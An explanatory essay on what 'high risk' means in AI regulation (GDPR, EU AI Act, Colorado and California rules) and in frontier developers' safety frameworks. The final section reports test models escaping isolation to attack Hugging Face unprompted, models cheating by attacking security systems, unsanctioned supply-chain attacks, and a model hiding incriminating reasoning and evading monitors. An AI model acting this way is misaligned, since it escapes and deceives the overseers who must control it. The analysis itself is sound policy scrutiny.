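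For image software, trials so far support Ghassemi and colleagues, because heat maps have done little to protect doctors from bad predictions. Their case is weaker where a short scoring system works as well as a neural network. In those cases, Rudin's proposal has few drawbacks and makes the model easier to inspect. A readable model still needs validation because its rules can be wrong.

### What patients might need to know

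Explanations may be worth requiring even if they never help a doctor catch an error. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions if they have no insight into why a company or institution made them. The paper covers matters such as credit, insurance and jobs, but its argument also applies to some medical decisions. An explanation might show a patient at the back of an emergency queue that the triage program had used someone else's blood pressure. Validation can't replace this kind of explanation, because a low error rate doesn't show whether the program made a mistake in a particular patient's case.

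To challenge the decision, she needs to know which facts the program used and how much the hospital relied on it, which is close to what Article 86 requires. She doesn't need a heat map or a full account of the network's calculations. An inaccurate explanation could lead her to challenge the wrong thing. Article 86 doesn't help the patient whose melanoma the lesion app missed, though she has just as much reason to ask what went wrong.

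Some people also argue that patients can't give informed consent to treatment if nobody can explain the advice behind it. This seems too demanding for many decisions. A patient deciding whether to have a mole removed on an app's advice needs to know the chance that it is cancer, the risks of removing it or leaving it, and how reliable the app is for people like her, which good documentation can show.

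Consent is a bigger problem when a program's advice depends on a value judgement. Suppose a program ranks cancer treatments by how many months each is likely to add to a patient's life. A patient who would accept a shorter life to avoid months in hospital needs to know how the treatments were ranked before she agrees to the top choice, and she can't learn this from the program's accuracy figures.

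## High risk to a person: data protection and laws on consequential decisions

The AI Act and the medical device rules put a system in a risk class before anyone uses it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation planning a particular use of personal data must judge for itself whether that use poses a high risk to people. Colorado, California and several other governments have written rules that depend on the decision a system helps to make about a person.

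Suppose a letting agency wants to use a program that scores each applicant for a flat from 0 to 100 to estimate how likely they are to pay the rent. The program uses bank statements, credit records and a database of past eviction cases. Whether the law treats this tenant score as high-risk depends on where the agency is, and often on how its staff use it.

### The GDPR's case-by-case test

Under Article 35 of the GDPR, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. In the assessment, it must describe the planned use, consider whether that use is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out how it will reduce them.

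The GDPR doesn't define "high risk". Under its preamble, organisations should consider how likely and how severe the harm is. Article 35 lists three cases that always require a data protection impact assessment: extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects on them, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. National regulators publish lists of further cases.

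For anything not on these lists, organisations can consult guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators adopted in 2017. The table applies the guidelines' nine criteria to the tenant score.

| Criterion | Does the tenant score meet it? |
|---|---|
| Evaluating or scoring people | Yes |
| Automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | If the agency rejects low scores automatically |
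| Systematic monitoring | No |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Probably, because of the bank statements |
| Large scale | Depends on the number of applicants |
| Matching or combining data sets | Yes |
| Vulnerable people | For some applicants, such as asylum seekers |
| New technology, or a new use of it | Possibly |
| Keeping people from a right, a service or a contract | Yes |

The regulators advise that a use meeting two of the criteria needs an assessment in most cases. One criterion can be enough. An organisation that thinks a use meeting two criteria is not high risk should record its reasons. The tenant score clearly meets three, so the agency should carry out an assessment.

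Like the international regulators' table for medical software, the nine criteria do not include how often a program is wrong. This is reasonable for a rule that only determines who must do an assessment, because the agency may not know the error rate until it has done one.

### Asking the regulator when the risk stays high

Under Article 36 of the GDPR, an organisation must consult the regulator before it starts processing personal data if its assessment shows a high risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. Read literally, the article covers any use that would be high-risk without safeguards, which would require consultation on nearly every assessed project. The regulators take it to mean residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, and the GDPR's preamble supports this reading.

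"High risk" therefore refers to the risk before safeguards in Article 35 and the risk that remains after them in Article 36. Suppose the agency finds that the eviction database often confuses people who share a name. If the agency starts matching dates of birth as well and has someone check every match, it may reasonably conclude that the remaining risk is no longer high. If it can't fix the problem, it must consult the regulator, who has eight weeks to reply and can take six more in complex cases. The regulator can also ban the agency from using the database this way.

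The agency makes both judgements itself, and the regulator may not see them unless it asks. A company that doesn't want to wait 14 weeks has a reason to decide that its safeguards work.

In 2025 the European Commission proposed making more duties depend on this threshold. Under its May proposal, organisations with fewer than 750 employees would have to keep records of their data use only if that use was likely to result in a high risk. Under its November proposal, organisations would have to report a data breach to the regulator only if the breach was likely to result in a high risk, whereas the GDPR required a report unless a risk was unlikely. The November proposal would also replace national lists of the uses that do and don't need an impact assessment with EU-wide ones. Neither proposal changed the threshold in Article 35, but under the November one, an agency that underestimated a risk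 could fail to tell the regulator about a leak as well as fail to do the assessment.

### The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act also requires an assessment before a system is used, but the deployer doesn't have to decide whether the risk is high. The duty depends on whether Annex III lists the system and on who uses it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services. It also applies to anyone who uses a listed system for credit scoring or pricing life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. A private employer that ranks job applicants with a high-risk tool therefore doesn't normally need this assessment, though it very probably needs one under the GDPR.

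The deployer must describe how it will use the system and how often, which groups of people the system could affect, the specific harms they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. The duty applies to the first use of a system, and deployers may rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, according to the text of the article reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*. The deployer must update the information when it changes.

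The deployer must also send the assessment's results to the national market surveillance authority, whatever they show. Under the GDPR, it would contact the regulator only if the risk remained high after mitigation. The authority will therefore hear about more systems, but it will have less chance to intervene before their first use because Article 27 doesn't make the deployer wait for advice.

*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) set out elements for a model template two years before an official one existed. In a notice of 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the European Commission invites comments on the official draft until 15 January 2027. The draft is a questionnaire that follows the order of Article 27 of the AI Act, and deployers will have to use the final version.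 The duty to carry out the assessment begins on 2 December 2027. An organisation that has already done a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) under the GDPR can refer to it instead of repeating the work. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the two assessments in a 64-page form, but has separate questions on whether each is necessary, because an organisation can need one without the other.

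Annex III doesn't mention private rentals, but it lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, and the Act's preamble gives access to housing as one reason credit scores matter. If the tenant score counts as an evaluation of creditworthiness, it is high-risk, and even a private agency must do the assessment under Article 27. If it only predicts whether a tenant will be noisy, it is probably not on the list. In both cases, the agency would have to consider Article 35 of the GDPR.

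### Colorado's 2024 act, word by word

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to place broad restrictions on private companies' use of AI, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and urged lawmakers to improve it before it took effect.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines a high-risk system as one that, when deployed, "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision".

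- **"When deployed"** refers to what the system does in use. The EU list depends mainly on the purpose that the provider states.
- **A "consequential decision"** has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether someone gets one of eight things, or on its cost or terms. The eight are education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.
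- **A "substantial factor"** is something generated by an AI system that assists in making the decision and is capable of altering the outcome. The definition expressly includes any prediction or recommendation about a person that serves as a basis for the decision.

This definition sets no minimum size for a "substantial factor", although in ordinary English the phrase means a large one. A tenant score that changed one decision in a thousand would be capable of altering the outcome. The act did exempt systems intended for narrow procedural tasks, though, in wording close to that of the EU's Article 6(3).

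Companies using high-risk systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. They would have had to run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact at least once a year, with exceptions for some small firms. They would also have had to tell people about the system before a decision, explain any adverse decision, and let them correct wrong data and appeal.

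Colorado's original AI Act never took effect. Its start date was moved from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement during a legal challenge (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May Governor Polis signed a replacement, which Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute to complaints from industry and the federal government. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it.

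### What replaced "high-risk" in Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers "automated decision-making technology" that a company uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision, and no longer uses the term "high-risk". An output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis" (more than negligible) factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

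Under the new test, the output must have affected the decision, whereas the old test required only that it could alter the decision. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* rightly calls this a higher bar. It is also harder to check, because someone has to work out what the letting agent would have done without the score.

An agency that uses the tenant score in this way must post a clear notice where applicants will see it. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to tell her in plain language what part the score played and how to find out more. She can then have wrong data corrected, such as an eviction that belongs to someone with the same name, but she can't demand that the score itself be corrected. She can also ask for a review of the decision by a trained person who has the power to change it, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

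She can't sue under the new law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 companies will usually have 60 days to put things right first.

### Proving that a score made a difference

In August 2026, Colorado's attorney general published two versions of draft rules on how to tell whether an output materially influenced a decision. Under the stricter version, the law firm Ogletree Deakins explains, a factor is negligible only if its effect is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and it doesn't become negligible just because other factors mattered more. According to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, the other version would make it easier for companies to show that they were outside the law. The attorney general chose the less strict version in October.

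Both versions contained a presumption, set out by the law firm Seyfarth, that a score is a material influence if it relates to the person, the decision-maker reviewed it or used it to screen what she saw, and it is consistent with the outcome. The company can rebut this with evidence. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top of it.

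Business groups object to the presumption. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argues that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the same conclusion as the program for independent reasons.

This is true, and the effect could be large. Suppose a letting agent reads the program's score for every applicant but gives it no weight. If she and the program each judge 90% of applicants correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of them. The presumption would then apply to 82% of her decisions, even though the score affected none of them.

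But a rule without the presumption would have a worse problem, because a rejected applicant can't know how the agent reached her decision, while the agency can keep notes. Crenshaw acknowledges that the October draft lets companies rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. If an agency keeps no such evidence and is wrongly covered, it usually only has to send a letter and look at an application again.

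Fixed cut-offs are harder to deal with. AFSA (2026), which represents lenders, asked that consistently applied rules, including credit score cut-offs, count as evidence against material influence. Crenshaw reports that the October draft recognises consistently applied hard cut-offs. This makes sense for a rule such as "the rent must be under half of the applicant's income", which the agency could apply by hand. But a credit score is a computed judgement about a person. If a cut-off on a credit score can be an independent factor, the letting agency could say the same about rejecting everyone whose tenant score is below 60. The law would then not cover the score in the case where it has the most influence, so the final rules should not recognise cut-offs that depend on the program's own output.

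Crenshaw also opposes two parts of the draft that would help rejected tenants. One would give them access to their final score, which he says could reveal how a company's model works. The other would make companies name their data sources, including particular databases. He would prefer general categories. But an applicant with someone else's eviction on her record needs to know which database to correct, and a category like "public records" would not identify it.

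### California and the US federal government

California's rules on automated decisions also take full effect on 1 January 2027. They apply to "significant decisions" about finance, housing, education, employment and health care (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The rules cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

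This test is much narrower than Colorado's, but it gives people more protection when it is met. In general, businesses must either let people opt out of the automated process or offer an appeal to someone who can overturn the result. The rules also leave out many small landlords, because they apply only to businesses that have revenue above about $28 million, have data on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or get more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's law has no such size limits.

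The two states also differ on decisions to offer someone worse terms. Suppose the agency accepts an applicant with a low score but asks for a deposit of three months' rent. Colorado's 2024 act covered the cost and terms of housing. The new Colorado law covers a higher price only if it is reasonably likely to materially limit access, which a large deposit might well do. California's rules cover only decisions to provide or deny the service.

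US federal agencies follow a separate policy for their own use of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, applies to "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision. The memorandum replaced one from 2024 that had two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, and offer people a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in particular cases.

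### South Korea, Vietnam and Brazil

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also uses the term "high-impact AI", for systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights in listed areas such as energy, health care, transport and public services. The list includes evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, with hiring and loan screening as examples. A tenant score isn't mentioned but seems similar enough to qualify. Companies must check whether a system is high-impact and can ask the science ministry to confirm. For a high-impact system, they need a risk management plan, human oversight, and a way to explain the system's results as far as technically possible.

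Other countries have kept the older term, "high risk". Under Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, providers classify their systems as high, medium or low risk before use. High-risk systems are those that could significantly harm people's lives, health or lawful interests, among other things. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that lists high-risk uses, much as EU law does, and lets regulators add more.

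"High-impact" is arguably the more accurate term for most of these definitions. They depend on how much a decision matters to the person affected.

### One tenant score under four tests of influence

The American rules all cover decisions about housing, or use wording that would, but they differ in how much a system's output must influence the decision. The table compares four ways the letting agency might use the tenant score. The federal memorandum doesn't apply to private agencies, so its column only shows how its wording would apply if it did.

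| How the agency uses the score | Colorado 2024: capable of altering the outcome | Colorado 2026: materially influences | Federal wording: principal basis | California: substantially replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone below 60 automatically | Yes | Yes, unless the cut-off counts as independent | Yes | Yes |
| An agent follows the score and checks nothing else | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
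| An agent checks income and references, and uses the score in close cases | Yes | Probably | Probably not | No |
| An agent decides first and looks at the score afterwards | Probably | Probably not | No | No |

Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the program gives low scores to 50 who would have paid their rent. If the agent automatically rejects everyone with a low score, all 50 lose the flat. If the agent uses the score only in close cases, and a fifth of the 50 are close cases, ten lose it because of the score. Fewer people are harmed when the score has less influence, which is a good reason for a law to consider influence. But each of those ten is harmed as much as they would have been by automatic rejection, and California's rules don't protect them.

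Another weakness of California's test is that it can exempt an agency whose agent almost always follows the score. Suppose the agent understands the score, reads the whole file and has full authority to decide, but still goes along with 98% of the low scores. The agency rejects about 49 of the 50 good tenants, almost as many as with no human at all, yet the rules don't apply to it. This is plausible, because a biased model made the clinicians in Sarah Jabbour's pneumonia study less accurate even though they had training and authority. Colorado's presumption would at least require the agency to show that its agent had thought independently.

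CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, makes the opposite complaint, that Colorado's threshold is significantly lower than California's and that its broad wording could disrupt routine business. An agency operating in both states could be covered in one and not the other for the same work. The burden seems tolerable for a large agency, since Colorado mostly requires notices, records and a review of the decision, but it may be harder for a landlord with three flats.

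Companies that produce scores often say that they don't make decisions. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued this before the EU's Court of Justice. In 2023 the court held that producing a score can itself be a decision based solely on automated processing, which the GDPR limits, if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. SafeRent, an American company that scores tenants, made the same argument about housing decisions when applicants sued it for discrimination. A federal judge let important parts of the case proceed, and in 2024 the company settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing. Neither case depended on whether anyone had labelled the score high-risk.

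### Whether to give up the words "high-risk"

Colorado's 2024 AI act already limited its high-risk label to systems that played a part in a consequential decision. Supporters of the state's new law say that the old label covered too much, and two articles exaggerate the difference between the laws. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) contrasts the new law with one that treats "every AI-adjacent business tool" as high-risk. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes the new law as applying only to consequential decisions, unlike the 2024 act.

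The 2026 law is broader than the 2024 act in some ways. The 2024 act covered AI systems, which infer how to produce their outputs. The 2026 law covers any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce an output for a decision about someone, apart from listed exceptions such as spreadsheets that need human analysis. It could therefore cover a simple points formula, and Crenshaw asks the attorney general to exclude tools that only apply fixed criteria set by people. The law also protects people from outside Colorado who apply for something there. It is narrower in other ways, because it drops legal services and exempts medical devices overseen by the FDA and most uses by health-care organisations.

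A better argument for dropping the label is that "high-risk" suggests someone has found a system dangerous, when they have only established that it affects an important decision. The phrase "materially influences a consequential decision" is clumsy, but it makes clear to a company what to check and doesn't imply that an accurate tenant score is dangerous.

Critics worry that narrower definitions of high risk exclude systems that should be covered. In December 2024, the software industry group BSA (2024) proposed limiting Colorado's high-risk category to systems whose intended purpose is to make a consequential decision. Under that definition, a company selling tenant scores could have argued that its product wasn't high-risk because it only advises landlords, who make the decisions. The EU's rights agency, FRA (2025), has a related concern that systems exempted under the AI Act because they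 perform simple or preparatory tasks can still affect people's rights if they produce inaccurate results.

FRA's point also applies to Colorado's new law. Suppose a program only sorts court records into applicants' files, and it puts a record of someone else's eviction into one of them. It gives no score or recommendation, so it probably falls under the law's exception for tools that only organise information for human review. But the agent who reads the file will very likely reject the applicant. A test based on how much an output influences a decision can therefore miss a program that gets the facts wrong.

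The other drawback of Colorado's change is that the state dropped the duty to take care against discrimination. Levi and Ghaemmaghami say the new law centres on transparency. Colorado could have renamed its category and kept the duties, as the federal memorandum did when it required testing for "high-impact" systems. Existing discrimination law still applies, and in October the privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules under the new act. But rules can only build on the duties in the statute, most of which concern individual decisions.

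A rejected applicant's letter describes only her own case, so if the tenant score marks down applicants from one ethnic group, every letter may still look reasonable. Only a comparison across many applicants would reveal the pattern. The 2024 act would have required most larger agencies to check for such patterns every year. The 2026 act doesn't, although the state's privacy law partly fills the gap for companies that handle a lot of personal data. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* require those companies to assess profiling that poses certain foreseeable risks, such as unfair treatment, whether or not a human takes part in the decision.

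## High as a level of dangerous capability in developers' safety frameworks

Lawmakers can classify a tenant score by the decision it affects because it has only one use. Developers of frontier models can't list all of a model's thousands of possible uses in advance, so they rate how much harm it could help someone do or could do by itself. In documents called safety frameworks, they explain these ratings, name capability thresholds and promise stronger safeguards for models that cross them.

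*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, compares developers' safety frameworks. Developers commonly say they will test models in ways that don't underestimate their abilities, halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready, and update the policy from time to time. Each company chooses its own thresholds.

### Capability before safeguards

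Most of these ratings describe a model without its safeguards, so they can rank models differently than a measure of risk would. Suppose 200 criminals a year try to use each of two models, P and Q, for a major cyberattack. Without safeguards, half of them would succeed with P, but P's safeguards stop 99.5% of those attacks, so one succeeds every two years. Only 2% would succeed with Q, but Q has no safeguards, so four attacks succeed every year. P gets the higher capability rating, although Q leads to eight times as many successful attacks.

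A high rating is still useful because it helps the developer judge how much depends on its safeguards, and so how much to spend on them. If someone stole P's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and removed the safeguards, the same 200 criminals would carry out 100 attacks a year, whereas Q can't become much more harmful than it already is.

### OpenAI's change from risk to capability

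OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It graded risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each model received one grade before safeguards and another after. OpenAI could release a model only if its grade after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or lower. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, summarises these rules as limits on deployment or development based on risk levels.

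The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) redefined High and Critical as levels of capability. OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" because it had not used them in its work. A model that reaches High now keeps that rating however good its safeguards are, but OpenAI may release it once the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

"High" therefore changed meaning. Under the first version, OpenAI could not release a model that was still graded high after safeguards. By 2026 it was selling models rated High, among them GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't prove that the company had become less careful, since under the first version it could also release a dangerous model if safeguards brought its grade down to medium. But release used to depend on a named grade, and it now depends on a judgement about whether the remaining risk is small enough, with no stated numerical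 threshold.

### Which dangers OpenAI tracks

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets thresholds for a capability only if the danger meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** Someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the danger.
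3. **Severe.** The harm would reach the scale in the definition.
4. **Net new.** People could not do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** The harm comes at once, or nobody could feasibly stop or repair it.

Three areas meet OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped persuasion because it decided that it didn't fit the criteria, and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Tool A, the hypothetical hiring program, would not get a rating under this framework, because wrongly rejecting 10,000 applicants a year would not cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

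A serious danger may not meet the criterion on measurement if it is hard to test. OpenAI puts some of these dangers in a second group, which it studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. They include the possibility that a model will deliberately underperform in tests or undermine its own safeguards, either of which could make ratings in the three main areas unreliable.

In general, a High model makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, whereas a Critical model could open routes with no ready precedent. The table gives simplified thresholds for two of the areas.

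| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, shown by a better-than-human research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |

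A model with High capability needs security controls while OpenAI develops it. If that capability is in weapons or cybersecurity, the model also needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model with Critical capability needs safeguards against severe harm during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

To rate a model, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests and gives it the best tools available. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because users may later find ways to make it more capable. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. The model's level doesn't depend on how often people will try to misuse it. The group considers that afterwards, when it judges the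 safeguards.

Journalists often describe High capability as "high risk". Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) refers to "high-risk capability areas", and its list still includes persuasion, which OpenAI had removed 16 months earlier. OpenAI has contributed to the confusion by writing about "high-risk capabilities" and a rival's "high-risk system" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new levels. A High rating does not make a model a high-risk AI system under the EU AI Act.

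### How Astra came to be rated Critical

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The models broke through the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so had not been monitoring it.

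OpenAI was then developing a different model, Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It confirmed the rating, the first of its kind, on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because its training data might have included the answers, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give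 an ordinary user account full control.

This is impressive, but a strict reader could doubt that Astra met the first part of the Critical threshold, which requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems. Besides the V8 tests, OpenAI's public account describes attacks on only one browser and one operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports a 39% success rate on hard challenges with real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenges in the top "Elite" category.

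A model can also qualify through the second part, by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. The best outside evidence on this came three months later, in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a UK government body, had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

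| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. Until April 2026, no model had completed even the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

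Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses the limits of the test. The models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards was right because the rating is about what a model can do without them. The lack of defenders matters more, because a real security team would have had about 15 hours in a typical run to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and shut it out. The evidence as a whole makes the Critical rating reasonable, though it doesn't show how many real companies the model could break into.

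### Whether OpenAI halted development

The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had no such standard at the time and expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet its new security controls. On 18 August, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at that point. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August.

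But some Astra training continued because it already met the new requirements. OpenAI also describes the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident, so it's unclear how much of the delay the halt clause caused.

OpenAI announced several requirements for work on Astra:

- Code that a model writes must run in strongly isolated environments.
- A single security failure must not be enough to give a model access to the internet or other internal networks.
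- Automated monitors must check the model whenever it uses tools, with the aim of raising an alert within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.
- Before release, safeguards must robustly prevent criminals from using Astra for serious attacks, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own.

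These are substantial requirements, but they appear in a series of blog posts that don't specify how well each safeguard has to work, so an outsider can't use them to check whether a model passes. The 2025 framework at least has an appendix that illustrates safeguards and ways to test them.

OpenAI promised on 18 August to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says OpenAI was still working out how to codify its new practices. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough, and OpenAI treats it as an aspiration. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, covers protections from research to public release. OpenAI does not seem to have published a third version of the framework by early December, and it was still using the Critical level in November, when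 it gave that rating to GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI can argue that it complied, because the halt clause applies to models that have reached Critical, and OpenAI had specified the safeguards by the time it gave Astra that rating. This reading fits the wording but makes the clause weak. OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough, so the halt could begin and end on the same day. A stronger clause would apply as soon as the company can't rule out that a model has reached Critical, and would require it to publish the standard before work resumes.

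### Whether Astra's safeguards were enough

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported two days earlier that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity features.

In OpenAI's tests of requests designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This refusal rate is less reassuring if an attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but much of the protection still has to come from OpenAI's other safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous output and staff who investigate suspicious accounts.

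The evidence about what Astra does on its own is mixed. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original environment, and Astra never did. But on 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results come from artificial settings, but the Institute's finding makes it harder to accept OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model so far, because good behaviour in a test built around one known incident may not carry over to other situations.

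OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI counts monitoring as one of its main safeguards, so the residual risk from a Critical model could rise even if its hacking skills stayed the same.

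### How other companies define their levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Like OpenAI's thresholds, they cover weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. Unlike OpenAI's, they also cover harmful manipulation, meaning the misuse of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. The two companies disagree about whether such a framework should include something close to persuasion.

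Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 graded risk as moderate, high or critical. A model was high-risk if it gave significant help towards a catastrophic attack but was not enough to make one possible. Meta would not release such a model until safeguards reduced the risk to moderate. A model was a critical risk if it would uniquely enable such an attack and Meta could not reduce the danger in the planned deployment. Meta would stop developing a model in this category.

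Microsoft also published a framework in February 2025, with four grades from low to critical. It planned to add safeguards to models graded high or critical, then retest them to check that they had dropped to medium or low. This is close to OpenAI's 2023 approach.

| Framework | Does the top grade take account of safeguards? | What the grade below the top means for release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Yes, in the second of two grades | No release if the grade after safeguards is high |
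| OpenAI, 2025 | No | Release allowed with sufficient safeguards |
| Meta, 2025 | Yes, because the risk must be impossible to mitigate | No release until the risk is moderate |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Assessed before safeguards and again after them | Release after safeguards bring the grade down |

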